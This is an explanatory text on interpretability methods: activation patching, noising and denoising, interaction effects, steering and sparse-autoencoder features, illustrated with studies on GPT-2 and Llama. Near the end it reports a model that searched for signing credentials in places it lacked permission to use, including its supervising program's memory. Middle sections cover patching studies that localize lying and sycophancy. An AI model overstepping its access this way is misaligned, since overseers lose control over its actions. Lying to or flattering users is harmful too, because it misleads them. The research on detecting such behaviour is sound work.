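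In denoising, the third run uses the corrupted sentence. The experimenter replaces the head's output with the stored clean output, lets the later layers run, and measures how far the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" rises above its value in the ordinary corrupted run. In noising, the third run uses the clean sentence. The experimenter replaces the head's output with the stored corrupted output and measures how far the logit difference falls. To search for important heads, the experimenter repeats the third run for each of the 144 heads.

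Researchers often express both results as a share of the gap between the two ordinary runs:

share restored by denoising = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

share lost by noising = (clean − patched) / (clean − corrupted)

If the logit difference is 3.5 on the clean sentence and 0 on the corrupted one, and denoising a head raises it to 0.7, the head restores 20% of the gap. Noising the same head might lower the logit difference to 1.4, a loss of 60%. The two percentages can differ because the head works alongside corrupted activations in denoising and clean activations in noising.

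### Restoring a behaviour and maintaining it

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe a successful denoising patch as evidence that the patched activations were "sufficient to restore" the behaviour, and a successful noising patch as evidence that they were "necessary to maintain" it. Neither result implies the other. This is still the standard interpretation, and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes it in almost the same terms.

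Heimersheim and Nanda explain the difference with the two gates from the toy network. Denoising one part at a time misses an AND gate, and noising one part at a time misses an OR gate. In a transformer, heads in series can form an AND gate, since a later head may depend on an earlier head's output. Heads that do the same job in parallel, including backup heads, can form an OR gate.

The results also depend on the order in which components act. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer raises the logit of "Prize" when both words are present. The corrupted prompts consist of random words. Noising the head, the neuron or the input embedding of either word breaks the completion, so noising identifies every part. Denoising restores the completion only when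 applied to the neuron. The head's clean output supplies only "Nobel", and the clean embedding of "Peace" supplies only "Peace". The neuron's clean activation is enough by itself because the model computed it in a run where both words were present.

A late component can therefore pass the sufficiency test by carrying a result that earlier components computed. Heimersheim and Nanda conclude that a set of activations that restores a behaviour is a cross-section of the circuit. The set covers the routes to the output at some point in the network but may leave out everything before that point. In the extreme case, copying the entire final residual stream from the clean run restores any behaviour without identifying a mechanism.

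If a denoising patch does not change the output, the experimenter can conclude only that the patched component was not enough by itself. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability techniques for non-experts, incorrectly states that this result means "the relevant information was encoded elsewhere". In the Nobel example, denoising the head changes nothing, although the head carries half of what the neuron needs.

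Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, classified a circuit's connections by comparing the results of noising and denoising. They added a third gate, ADDER, in which each input contributes its own amount to the output. A connection that matters only under noising belongs to an AND gate, one that matters only under denoising belongs to an OR gate, and one that matters under both belongs to an ADDER gate.

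On the name task in GPT-2 small, they checked the gate labels by removing one or two connections into the same component. For AND gates, removing one did about as much damage as removing two. For OR gates, removing one did little damage. For ADDER gates, removing two did clearly more damage than removing one. The connections into OR gates came almost entirely from heads with the same function, and those into AND gates typically came from heads with different functions, as expected if OR gates reflect redundancy and AND gates reflect cooperation.

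The classification depends on how many connections each search keeps. If the noising search keeps many more than the denoising search, some ADDER connections are mislabeled as AND. Chen and colleagues therefore kept about the same number in both. But when both searches keep the same number, the number of connections found only by noising must equal the number found only by denoising. Their choice therefore makes the AND and OR counts about equal, regardless of the network.

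### The pure indirect effect and the interaction term

Gates are a special case, since most components have graded effects. Vaidyanathan and colleagues derived what the two directions measure in general, using methods that statisticians developed for tracing how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate variable. The derivation needs the following symbols:

- a is the clean input and a′ is the corrupted input.
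- M is the component, and M(a) and M(a′) are its activations on the two inputs.
- Y is the outcome, such as the logit difference. Y(a) and Y(a′) are its values in the two ordinary runs.
- Y(a′, M(a)) is the outcome when the model runs on the corrupted input with M set to its clean activation, which is the denoising run.
- Y(a, M(a′)) is the outcome when the model runs on the clean input with M set to its corrupted activation, which is the noising run.

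Denoising measures the pure indirect effect, or PIE. Noising measures the natural indirect effect, or NIE:

PIE = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′)

NIE = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′))

The difference between them is the interaction, INT:

INT = NIE − PIE = Y(a) − Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a′)) + Y(a′)

Noising therefore measures PIE + INT. The pure indirect effect is what the component adds when everything that goes around it stays corrupted. The interaction is the extra effect, positive or negative, that the component has because the rest of the network is in its clean state. In a transformer something always goes around the component, since the residual stream carries the earlier layers' output past it. (Pearl originally used "natural indirect effect" for the quantity that Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the PIE, so the formula is a safer guide than the name.)

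For the toy gates, let M be component A. Both A and B are on for the clean input and off for the corrupted one.

| Gate | Y(a) | Y(a′, M(a)) | Y(a, M(a′)) | Y(a′) | PIE (denoising) | NIE (noising) | INT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A OR B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| A AND B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| A + B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

For the OR gate, INT is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. Each component can produce the output alone, so adding their separate effects would count the same output twice, and the −1 corrects for this. For the AND gate, INT is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1, because neither component produces any output alone and the whole output comes from the combination. When the effects are additive, INT is zero and the two directions agree.

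### One head, two measurements

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured both effects for all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of sentences. Each pair contains a sentence like the one about Mary and John and a three-name version of it. The table gives the average effects for some of the heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit.

| Head | Type | PIE (denoising) | INT | NIE (noising) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
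| L9H9 | name mover | +2.575 | −2.281 | +0.294 |
| L9H6 | name mover | +1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 |
| L3H0 | duplicate-token | 0.000 | +0.544 | +0.544 |
| L5H5 | induction | +0.020 | +1.062 | +1.082 |
| L4H11 | previous-token | +0.001 | +0.451 | +0.451 |
| L10H7 | negative name mover | −1.614 | +0.365 | −1.249 |

L9H9 has the largest denoising effect of any head in the model. Its clean output raises "Mary" over "John" by 2.575 even in a sentence about three other people. Noising it in the clean run lowers that preference by only 0.294, because the rest of the clean run offsets nearly 90% of the effect. Patching L9H6's clean output into the corrupted run helps the right answer, but so does replacing that output in the clean run. An experimenter who used only noising would conclude that this name mover harms the task.

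Duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads show the reverse pattern. Together, they detect that a name has occurred before and pass on where it occurred. Other heads, which Wang and colleagues call S-inhibition heads, then turn the name movers' attention away from the repeated name. Noising L5H5 lowers the metric by 1.082, but patching its clean output into the corrupted run has almost no effect.

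Denoising fails here, although the head supplies the same signal as in the clean run, because the corrupted sentence contains neither "Mary" nor "John". Even if the restored signal directed the name movers to the right position, they would copy a name such as "Anna", and the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" would barely change.

The choice of direction therefore changes which heads an automatic search would report. The published circuit contains 26 heads. The 26 heads with the highest noising effects include all nine of the circuit's duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads, but the top 26 by denoising include only one of them, L5H5, in 19th place. L9H9 falls from first place under denoising to 12th under noising, and several backup heads fall further.

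The sign of INT doesn't by itself identify a gate. L5H5 and L10H7 both have a positive interaction, but L5H5 helps the task and L10H7 harms it. The clean run supplies what L5H5 needs to be useful, and it offsets part of the damage from L10H7. Vaidyanathan and colleagues separated the two cases by noising pairs of heads. Noising the S-inhibition head L8H6 reduces the benefit from L5H5 by about 0.5, as expected for two steps in series. It also halves the harm from L10H7, from −1.25 to −0.62. The AND/OR account covers the first relationship but not the second, because it doesn't allow for a component that opposes the behaviour.

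These values are also averages over very different prompts. For 22 of the 26 circuit heads, PIE varies across sentence pairs by more than its average size.

Switching between noising and denoising would change the result for L9H9 almost ninefold, but some current software still treats the two directions as symmetric. *reward-lens* (2026), a library for studying models that score other models' answers, uses noising by default, and its documentation describes denoising as "the symmetric choice".

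### Why similar prompts hide the difference

The two directions sometimes agree almost perfectly. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all the heads in a model in each direction and calculated the correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if they are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. In GPT-2 small, the correlation was 0.996 on a task about making verbs agree with their subjects, where the corrupted prompt changes one word from singular to plural or the reverse. On the name task, it was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the names, but 0.509 when it used three unrelated names.

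Another task gives the model a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and tests whether it continues with a later year. The corrupted prompt replaces the last two digits of the first year with 01. The correlation was 0.513 in GPT-2 small and 0.10 in the larger GPT-2 XL. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation fell to 0.15 on the name task with three unrelated names.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues proved a formula that explains the pattern. Let δM be the change in the component's activation between the two inputs, and δB the change in everything that goes around it. Then

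INT = δM × H × δB

where H is the average curvature of the outcome, meaning how much the effect of changing one of these quantities depends on the other. (For real activations, δM and δB are vectors and H is a matrix of second derivatives.) The interaction is zero if the later layers simply add the two contributions, which is usually the case in compiled networks, whose weights researchers derive from a known program. Otherwise it shrinks as the prompts become more alike, and it shrinks faster than the effects themselves.

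Suppose the outcome is the component's output multiplied by the rest of the network's output, and both equal 1 on the corrupted input. If both equal 2 on the clean input, the four runs give

PIE = 2×1 − 1×1 = 1, NIE = 2×2 − 1×2 = 2, INT = 1

so noising reports twice the effect that denoising does. If both equal only 1.1 on the clean input, then

PIE = 1.1×1 − 1×1 = 0.1, NIE = 1.1×1.1 − 1×1.1 = 0.11, INT = 0.01

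and the two measures differ by only 10%. The network multiplies in both cases. The second pair of prompts simply doesn't move it far enough for the multiplication to show.

If the corrupted prompt only swaps the names, a name still repeats in both prompts, so the activations of heads that detect repetition differ less between them. Under noising, all four induction heads then drop out of the top 26, including L5H5, which ranks second when the corrupted prompt has three unrelated names. *From Approximation to Emergence* gives the common advice to remove the relevant information and otherwise keep the corrupted input as close as possible to the clean one, because a patch might otherwise restore the behaviour for an accidental reason. This is sound for isolating one variable, but it can hide heads that respond to a feature both prompts share.

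When noising and denoising give similar results, the component may therefore act independently, or the prompts may just have been nearly the same. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow prompt changes for exploring what each component tracks, and a wide range of changes for confirming a proposed circuit.

### A contrast between inputs and a level at one input

The theorem in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, by Abdallah Khemais, gives exact formulas for the mismatch between patching, which measures a contrast between two inputs, and deletion, which measures a level at one. The model in the theorem adds up the contributions of several components, which Khemais calls carriers, and makes one decision if the total is positive and the other if it is negative. Let c(x) be a carrier's contribution on input x. The receiver is the input on which the model runs,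 and the donor is the input that supplies the patch. Then

patching the carrier moves the total by c(donor) − c(receiver)

deleting the carrier moves the total by −c(receiver)

Suppose only two carriers contribute, each adding −0.5 on the receiver and +1 on the donor. The total is then −1 on the receiver and +2 on the donor.

| Intervention on the receiver | First carrier | Second carrier | Total | Decision |
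| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | negative |
| patch the first carrier | +1 | −0.5 | +0.5 | positive |
| delete the first carrier | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | negative |

Patching either carrier flips the decision, but deleting either one does not. Patching moves the total by 1.5, of which 0.5 comes from removing the old contribution and 1 from adding the new one. Deletion moves it by only the first 0.5. Both interventions remove the carrier's contribution to the negative decision, so an experimenter could use either to test whether that decision needs the carrier, and would get opposite answers. In Li and Janson's terms, the extra 1 is spoofing, because it comes from information about a different input.

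Conversely, a component can show no effect when patched in either direction and still be indispensable. Suppose a carrier contributes −3 on both inputs and everything else contributes +2 on the receiver. Patching the carrier changes nothing, but deleting it moves the total from −1 to +2 and flips the decision. Heimersheim and Nanda give a realistic example. Patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" can locate the components that distinguish the two people, but not the ones that register that the answer is a country, because their activations are the same on both prompts.

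By the same reasoning, mean ablation produces a shift of v − c(receiver), where v is the contribution of the average activation. If the average comes from corrupted prompts, as in Wang and colleagues' experiments, the shift is again a contrast, and the result should resemble noising more than deletion.

Khemais looked for the mismatch in small transformers trained to look up a value in a list of pairs. A marker indicated whether the network should use the next symbol directly as the key or decode it first. In one network, patching the first layer's MLP output from one format to the other restored a median of 104% of the gap and flipped the answer 85% of the time. Khemais then edited the weights to delete the part of this output that distinguished the formats. The network still answered 57% of the affected prompts correctly, and nearly all its errors came from using the symbol without decoding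 it.

This is weaker than the theoretical case. The block fails the test of strict necessity, but the network lost 43% of its answers, so the block still mattered. The theorem also assumes that deleting one carrier leaves the others unchanged. Khemais shows that this assumption generally fails for a real attention head, because the MLP block in the same layer takes the head's output as part of its input.

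### Renaming the behaviour renames the test

The experimenter chooses which run to call "clean" and which to call "corrupted", so the same computation, with the same numerical result, can be either denoising or noising. Suppose a model answers honestly under one prompt and lies under another, and a researcher copies some heads' activations from the honest run into the lying run. If the researcher is studying honesty, the honest run is clean and this is denoising, which tests whether the copied activations are sufficient for honesty. If the researcher is studying lying, the lying run is clean and this is noising, which tests whether the heads' original activations were necessary for the lie.

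Whether two heads form an OR gate or an AND gate also depends on the behaviour being described. If either head A or head B can make the model lie, they form an OR gate for lying and an AND gate for honesty, because honesty needs both heads in their honest state. In the notation above, replacing "lies" with "is honest" swaps a with a′ and reverses the sign of Y, so the NIE for lying becomes the PIE for honesty and INT changes sign. If a paper reports a component as sufficient or necessary without naming the behaviour, the reader can't tell which result it obtained.

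*Localizing Lying in Llama* (2023) shows how easily the two descriptions get mixed up. The experimenters gave Meta's 70-billion-parameter model LLaMA-2-70b-chat one prompt that asked for honest answers to true-false questions and another that asked for lies. They patched the heads in five layers from the honest run into the lying run, leaving out one head at a time. Only 46 heads, 0.9% of those in the model, affected accuracy when left out. The paper describes the aim as finding heads that "suffice" for truthful answers, and concludes that these are the heads that matter for lying.

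Both descriptions can be right, because the first concerns sufficiency for honesty and the second concerns necessity for lying. Neither implies that the 46 heads could make the model lie. To test that, the experimenters would have to copy the heads' lying activations into the honest run.

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) studies lying and sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong, but it treats the correct-answer run as clean and patches activations from that run into the wrong-answer run. A high score therefore means that patching a head can restore correct answers, which is evidence that the head is necessary for lying or sycophancy.

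A second experiment doesn't establish sufficiency if it only tests necessity again. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on examples where it always gave a sycophantic answer. Patching in the activations of four attention heads from a plain run lowered the sycophancy rate from 100% to 13.5%. Setting single heads to zero also raised accuracy on these examples, by up to 44%, and lowered accuracy in the plain run by at most 6%. The two results support each other, since the second shows that the effect doesn't depend on inserting activations from the plain run. But both experiments test whether sycophancy can be removed, so they leave open whether the four heads could make the model sycophantic in a plain run.

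Honest activations may stop a lie by disrupting it, without supplying any honesty. On a true-false question, a model that guesses at random is right half the time, so damage alone can make a lying model look more honest. *The Point of No Return* (2026) controls for this by also replacing the same heads' activations with ones from unrelated examples of deception. If these suppress the lie just as well, the honest content of the original patch was irrelevant. If they don't, it is fair to say that the honest activations supplied something.

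### Choosing the corrupted prompt and the metric

In early patching experiments, each research group corrupted prompts and scored results in its own way. Zhang and Nanda (2023) made the first systematic comparison of these methods in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. They tested only denoising and left noising for later work.

A prompt can be corrupted by adding large random numbers, called Gaussian noise, to the numbers that represent its key words, or by replacing those words with similar ones, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower". In a comparison on 145 pairs of factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, noise produced a clear peak of importance in the early-middle MLP layers. With replaced words, the peak was two to five times lower and no longer stood out.

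In the name task, the name movers gave the right name 58% of their attention on average on clean sentences. After random noise, they divided their attention almost evenly between the right name (26%) and the wrong one (21%). Restoring the S-inhibition heads then recovered only 49% of the logit difference, compared with 104% when the corrupted sentence used an ordinary name. This suggests that the restored heads supplied the right information in both cases, but noise had disturbed the parts of the network that use it. Denoising tests whether a component is sufficient given the rest of the corrupted run, so a corruption that breaks the rest of the network can make a sufficient component look insufficient. Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing words rather than adding noise wherever possible.

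The choice of which word to replace also matters. When Zhang and Nanda changed only the second mention of the repeated name, they found at most one of the three name movers using logit difference or probability. When they changed the first mention and the other name, they found all three with almost every method. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions, states more generally that the corrupted prompt "essentially defines the task". One set of its corrupted prompts changes the symbol of the right option, such as its letter, and another changes the option's content. A head that tracks only the symbol may matter for the first set but not the second.

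The metric can make effects in one direction hard to detect. When the second name was replaced, the original right answer had an average probability of 0.03 in the corrupted run. Since a probability can't fall below zero, no patch could lower this average by more than 0.03. Patching the negative name mover L11H10 lowered it by 0.022, too little to meet Zhang and Nanda's threshold. They did detect the head with the logit difference, which has no such floor.

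Heimersheim and Nanda point out that the logit difference also has a weakness. Suppose it is +3 on the clean prompt and −3 on a corrupted prompt that favours the other name. A patch that damages the model until its output favours neither name moves the logit difference from −3 to 0. The denoising formula counts this as restoring half of the gap. With noising, the same damage would count as losing half. They advise checking the two logits separately to see whether the right answer became more likely or the wrong one merely became less likely.

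Accuracy records only whether the answer is right, so it can create an interaction where the underlying scores have none. In Khemais's example with two carriers, suppose the donor is the clean input and the metric is the total. Denoising one carrier moves the total from −1 to +0.5, and noising it moves the total from +2 to +0.5. Both effects are 1.5, so INT is 0 and the carriers' effects add. If the metric is instead whether the total is positive, denoising changes the result from 0 to 1, noising leaves it at 1, and INT is −1, the value for an OR gate. An experimenter who measured only accuracy would call the carrier sufficient but not necessary, even though it changes the total by the same amount in both directions.

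## Steering and other interventions on directions

Ablation and patching usually replace everything a component outputs, but one component can carry several pieces of information. To test a single concept, researchers often intervene on a direction instead. An activation in GPT-2 small's residual stream is a list of 768 numbers, or a point in 768-dimensional space, and a direction in that space is a fixed mixture of those numbers. If a model represents truthfulness along one direction, moving the activation along it should change the truthfulness without changing the other information.

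### Adding a direction and projecting it out

Let h be an activation and v a direction, scaled to have length 1. The dot product v·h is the amount of v in h. Researchers mainly use two interventions:

steering: replace h with h + αv

projecting out: replace h with h − v(v·h)

Steering with strength α adds α units of v to h, regardless of how much h already contains. Projecting out v removes whatever amount h contains and changes nothing else. Suppose h = (5, 0) and v = (0.6, 0.8), so h contains 0.6 × 5 = 3 units of v. Steering with α = 2 gives (6.2, 1.6), which contains 5 units. Projecting out v instead gives (3.2, −2.4), which contains none.

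Steering supplies v where it was missing, so it tests sufficiency. Projecting out removes v, so it tests necessity.

Researchers sometimes steer with a negative α to remove a concept, but this can overshoot. If h contains 3 units of v, steering with α = −5 leaves −2 units, which later layers might process as the opposite of the concept instead of its absence. Projecting out v always leaves zero units, but zero may be an unusual amount of v, which is also a weakness of zero ablation. Projecting out is equivalent to steering with α = −(v·h), so the steering strength varies from prompt to prompt.

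Activation patching replaces an activation with one the model computed while processing another text. In steering, the experimenter chooses the direction and the strength, and the resulting activation may be one no text would produce. A successful denoising patch therefore shows that a state the model reaches when processing text is enough to restore a behaviour, while successful steering shows this only for a state the experimenter built.

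The simplest way to find the direction is to take the mean difference, which is the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it. Researchers can also train a probe, a simple classifier that detects the concept from the activations, and use its weights as the direction. A third option is to take the direction from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers call these directions features and label them by the texts that activate them.

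### Injecting and ablating the same features

In *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, Diera and Scherp (2026) tested the same SAE features for both sufficiency and necessity. They studied four relations between words: synonymy, antonymy, hypernymy (from "dog" to the more general "animal") and hyponymy (from "dog" to the more specific "beagle"). They placed word pairs in neutral sentences such as "A and B are connected" and trained a probe to identify the relation from the model's activations. For each relation in Llama 3.1 8B, they then selected the 256 of 32,768 features with the largest probe weights.

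They tested sufficiency by injecting these features into activations from unrelated pairs, such as "dog" and "table", and necessity by setting the features to zero on pairs that did have the relation. They scored both tests with a margin, the probe's logit for the relation minus its highest logit for any of the other three. They also measured changes in which relation the probe chose. The flip rate is the increase, after injection, in the share of unrelated pairs that the probe assigns to the relation. The drop rate is the share of related pairs that the probe labels correctly before zeroing but not after.

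| Relation | Flip rate (injection) | Drop rate (ablation) | Standardised margin, injection | Standardised margin, ablation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| synonymy | 0.66 | 0.24 | +2.14 | −0.35 |
| antonymy | 0.79 | 0.62 | +1.88 | −0.49 |
| hypernymy | 0.69 | 0.35 | +3.07 | −0.18 |
| hyponymy | 0.75 | 0.41 | +2.97 | −0.94 |

Injecting or ablating the same number of random features had less than 10% of the effect, so the results depend on which features the experimenters chose. In GPT-2, by contrast, the flip rate never exceeded 0.09.

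Diera and Scherp conclude that Llama encodes hypernymy redundantly, because the features are sufficient but not very necessary, and that hyponymy relies on a compact set of features. The flip and drop rates give little support for this contrast, since the gap between the two rates is 0.34 for both relations. The evidence for it is that ablation lowered the margins five times as much for hyponymy as for hypernymy. The drop rate also can't exceed the share of pairs that the probe originally labelled correctly, so it tends to be low for relations that are hard to read, such as synonymy.

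Both tests measure the probe's score, not the model's output, and Diera and Scherp say that they do not claim an effect on the model's predictions. They chose the features because the probe gives them large weights, so changing those features was bound to change its score. A linear probe also has no backup components, so "redundant" can mean only that other features carry evidence the probe can use, not that the model would compensate for a loss.

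Which test gave the higher rate also depended on the wording. Averaged over the four relations, the flip rate was 0.72 and the drop rate 0.40, so the features looked more sufficient than necessary. When the experimenters switched to a sentence they had not used in training, "A occurs with B", the flip rate fell to 0.48 and the drop rate rose to 0.56, which made the same features look slightly more necessary than sufficient.

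### Strength, coherence and random pushes

Even when the outcome is the model's own text, a successful push can have several explanations. One is that the push was much stronger than any natural variation. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) points to experiments that multiplied a feature's value by up to 15. Many researchers give the strength as a fraction of the activation's total length, which makes layers and models easier to compare. Readers also need to know the activation's natural range along v, because a push of 10% of the total length may still be enormous if the activation normally varies along v by only 1% of that length.

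Strong steering can also damage the output, and the damage may look like an effect. Walsh and Barkett (2026, *Representation Without Control*) steered Google's Gemma 3 4B while it answered gambling and investment questions that called for two whole numbers. At one steering strength, 222 of 648 replies did not consist of exactly two numbers. A program that extracts numbers from such replies can record a change in the model's choices when only the format has changed. Walsh and Barkett therefore repeated the analysis using only the well-formed replies.

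Steering with random directions tests whether a push works only because it disturbs the model. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, asked three models 4,000 factual questions and steered them with a direction for "unknown". They matched each random direction to this one by the average change it caused in the models' next-word predictions on neutral sentences. On questions that the models answered wrongly and inconsistently, steering with the "unknown" direction raised the rate of "I don't know" by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points in Llama, Qwen and Gemma. Random directions raised it by 7, 9 and 1 points, so most of the effect was specific to the "unknown" direction.

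The control gave the opposite result on another outcome, the correction of wrong answers. This test used questions where the model's main answer was wrong but at least one of five extra samples was right. Steering corrected 11%, 3% and 3% of these answers, and random directions corrected 6%, 6% and 9%, so the corrections are not good evidence that steering helps models recall facts. Sadeghi and Becker attribute them to small pushes on answers that were nearly tied.

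### A patch through an idle route

A direction can pass the random control and still work through a route that the model normally leaves idle. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this can happen even when the size of the push comes from real prompts. They patched along a single direction, so that prompt B's activation received the amount of v found on prompt A:

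patched activation = h_B + (v·h_A − v·h_B) v

Suppose an activation consists of two numbers. The first differs between prompts, but later layers don't use it. The second is 0 on every prompt, but the output equals its value, so changing it would change the output. Makelov and colleagues call the first number's direction causally disconnected and the second's dormant. Let the activations on prompts A and B be h_A = (1, 0) and h_B = (−1, 0), so the output is 0 on both prompts.

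Suppose we now patch along the diagonal, v = (0.71, 0.71). Prompt A contains 0.71 units of v and prompt B contains −0.71, so the patch adds 1.41 units of v to h_B, which is the same as adding (1, 1). The result is (0, 1), and the output rises from 0 to 1. The prompts differ only in the disconnected number, but the patch also changes the dormant number, which changes the output. The output stays at 0 if we patch either number alone or patch both, which gives h_A.

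Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the name task. They used pairs of sentences that differed only in which name came first, and searched for a direction that carried this order. Their search method, distributed alignment search, uses gradient descent to find the direction that, when patched, best produces the desired change, here a preference for the wrong name. They searched the residual stream after layer 8 and the hidden activations of that layer's MLP block, which Wang, Variengien and colleagues had not found to matter for the task. The table gives the percentage by which each patch lowered the logit difference. A value above 100% means that the model favours the wrong name on average.

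| Location | Found direction | Same direction without its disconnected part | Whole activation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MLP hidden activations | 46.7% | 13.5% | −8% |
| residual stream | 140.7% | 127.5% | 123.6% |

In the residual stream, all three patches have similar effects. In the MLP block, the effect mostly disappears without the disconnected part, and patching the whole activation slightly helps the model give the right name. Such blocks have many disconnected directions because they map their hidden activations to a smaller output. This one maps 3,072 hidden numbers to 768, so changes along at least 2,304 dimensions don't affect its output. The residual stream is less prone to this problem because everything that earlier layers contribute at that position passes through it.

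Makelov and colleagues replaced the block's weights with random numbers and still found a direction, with an even stronger effect. The search can therefore find a direction in a block that was never trained to carry the order of the names. The trained block could still carry the order in two signals that normally cancel. A patch along one direction would then separate them, while a patch of the whole activation would move both and change nothing. Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely, because their results suggest that nearly every MLP block between two communicating components contains such a direction.

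### The dispute over the word "illusion"

Makelov and colleagues called this an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed distributed alignment search, rejected the label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They agree that such directions will be common in MLP blocks. They consider this an ordinary fact about geometry, because activations naturally vary in ways that do not affect later layers, and any direction that follows this variation will have a disconnected part.

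They also argue that the test for an illusion rejects good explanations. Their example, taken from the original paper, is a small network with three hidden units. On input x, the units hold (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second unit plus the third, which equals x. The third unit therefore carries the signal. When the input is 1, setting the third unit to 5, its value on input 5, raises the output from 1 to 5.

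Wu and colleagues applied the test by splitting the third unit's direction, (0, 0, 1), into a part that doesn't affect the output, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a part that does, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with the second part alone raises the output only to 1.8, or 20% of the full effect. By the standard that Makelov and colleagues used in GPT-2, the obviously correct direction would count as an illusion.

This figure depends on leaving the responsive part at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues patch along directions of length 1. Wu and colleagues expected rescaling to that length to make the result worse, but it gives hidden values of (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5, so the true direction passes. The illusory direction in this network, the diagonal between the first two units, also passes. The output responds to only one direction, so the responsive parts of both become identical after rescaling.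 The example therefore shows a different weakness in the test, which is that it can't distinguish a real carrier from an illusory one in a network this small. GPT-2's MLP block responds to hundreds of directions, so the test has more to distinguish there.

The other objection is that the effect is too small. Patching the MLP direction changed the model's preferred name on only 4.2% of prompts, compared with 74.8% for the residual-stream direction. Wu and colleagues interpret this as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues reply that one component rarely determines the answer alone, and that three components with effects of this size would change it.

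Even if patching the direction changes the logit difference, the unpatched model may not use that direction. The simplest and most useful check here is to patch the whole activation. If that has no effect but patching only a direction within it does, the direction patch may have created a combination of values that the model never produces.

### Activations outside the usual range

Grant and colleagues compared natural activations with activations altered by mean-difference steering, SAE reconstruction and distributed alignment search. In every case, the altered activations were further from the natural ones than the natural ones were from each other. The researchers do not conclude that these methods are invalid, since a deviation that doesn't affect later layers is harmless for most purposes. But other deviations can activate parts of the network that are otherwise inactive.

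They built a small network in which this happens. It takes four numbers, a, b, c and d, and has three hidden units that can't go below zero:

unit 1 = max(0, 0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d − 0.5)

unit 2 = max(0, b − 0.5)

unit 3 = max(0, a + b − c − d)

The score is the sum of the units, and a positive score means class A. Each class has two natural inputs. The mean difference between the classes is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adding this difference to a class B input should change its classification to A.

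| Input (a, b, c, d) | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| class A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| class A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| class B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| class B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| steered B: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| steered B: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Steering switches both class B inputs to class A, but through different units. The input (0, 0, 1, 1) switches through unit 1, which natural class A inputs also use, while (0, 0, 1, 0) switches only through unit 3, which is inactive on every natural input. Someone who looked only at the score would count two successes and might conclude that the direction captures how the network recognises class A.

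As a check, Grant and colleagues moved the steered activation to the nearest mixture of natural class A inputs, and the effect disappeared. The nearest mixture is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the average of class A, and the network also gives it a score of 0. This is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the check would also remove the effect for the input that used unit 1. Looking at which units became active is more informative.

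An unnatural activation that leaves the answer unchanged in one context can also alter it in another. Grant and colleagues added a third class, C, and a context signal to the network. A context signal of 0.8 has no effect on the unsteered network, but it changes the answer to class C once steering has activated unit 3. They recommend reporting how far an intervention moves activations from their natural range, and repeating the intervention in several contexts.

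### One feature steered up and down

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes an SAE feature whose effect depended on steering strength in an unexpected way. A user had asked an early version of the model to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature, but the model lacked the credentials to sign it. It searched for them in places it had no permission to use, including the live memory of the program supervising it. The feature, which Anthropic labelled "unsafe and risky code", was active at several points and peaked when the model proposed reading that memory.

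Anthropic reran the episode from this transcript while steering the feature up or down. Steering in either direction reduced the search for credentials, at strengths well below those that made the output incoherent. With upward steering, the model often stopped, described the task as unsafe and refused. When steered downward, it tried to complete the task by ordinary means and did not consider searching the memory. In some other settings, moderate upward steering made the misaligned action more common, while stronger steering made it less common.

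Anthropic suggests that the feature represents both the risky action and a negative attitude toward it. A little more of the feature makes the action more likely to come up, and a lot more triggers a refusal. Some invented numbers show how this could explain all of the results:

| Level of the feature | Idea comes up | Model refuses if it does | Model searches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| very low | 10% | 0% | 10% |
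| low | 40% | 0% | 40% |
| medium | 80% | 10% | 72% |
| high | 95% | 80% | 19% |

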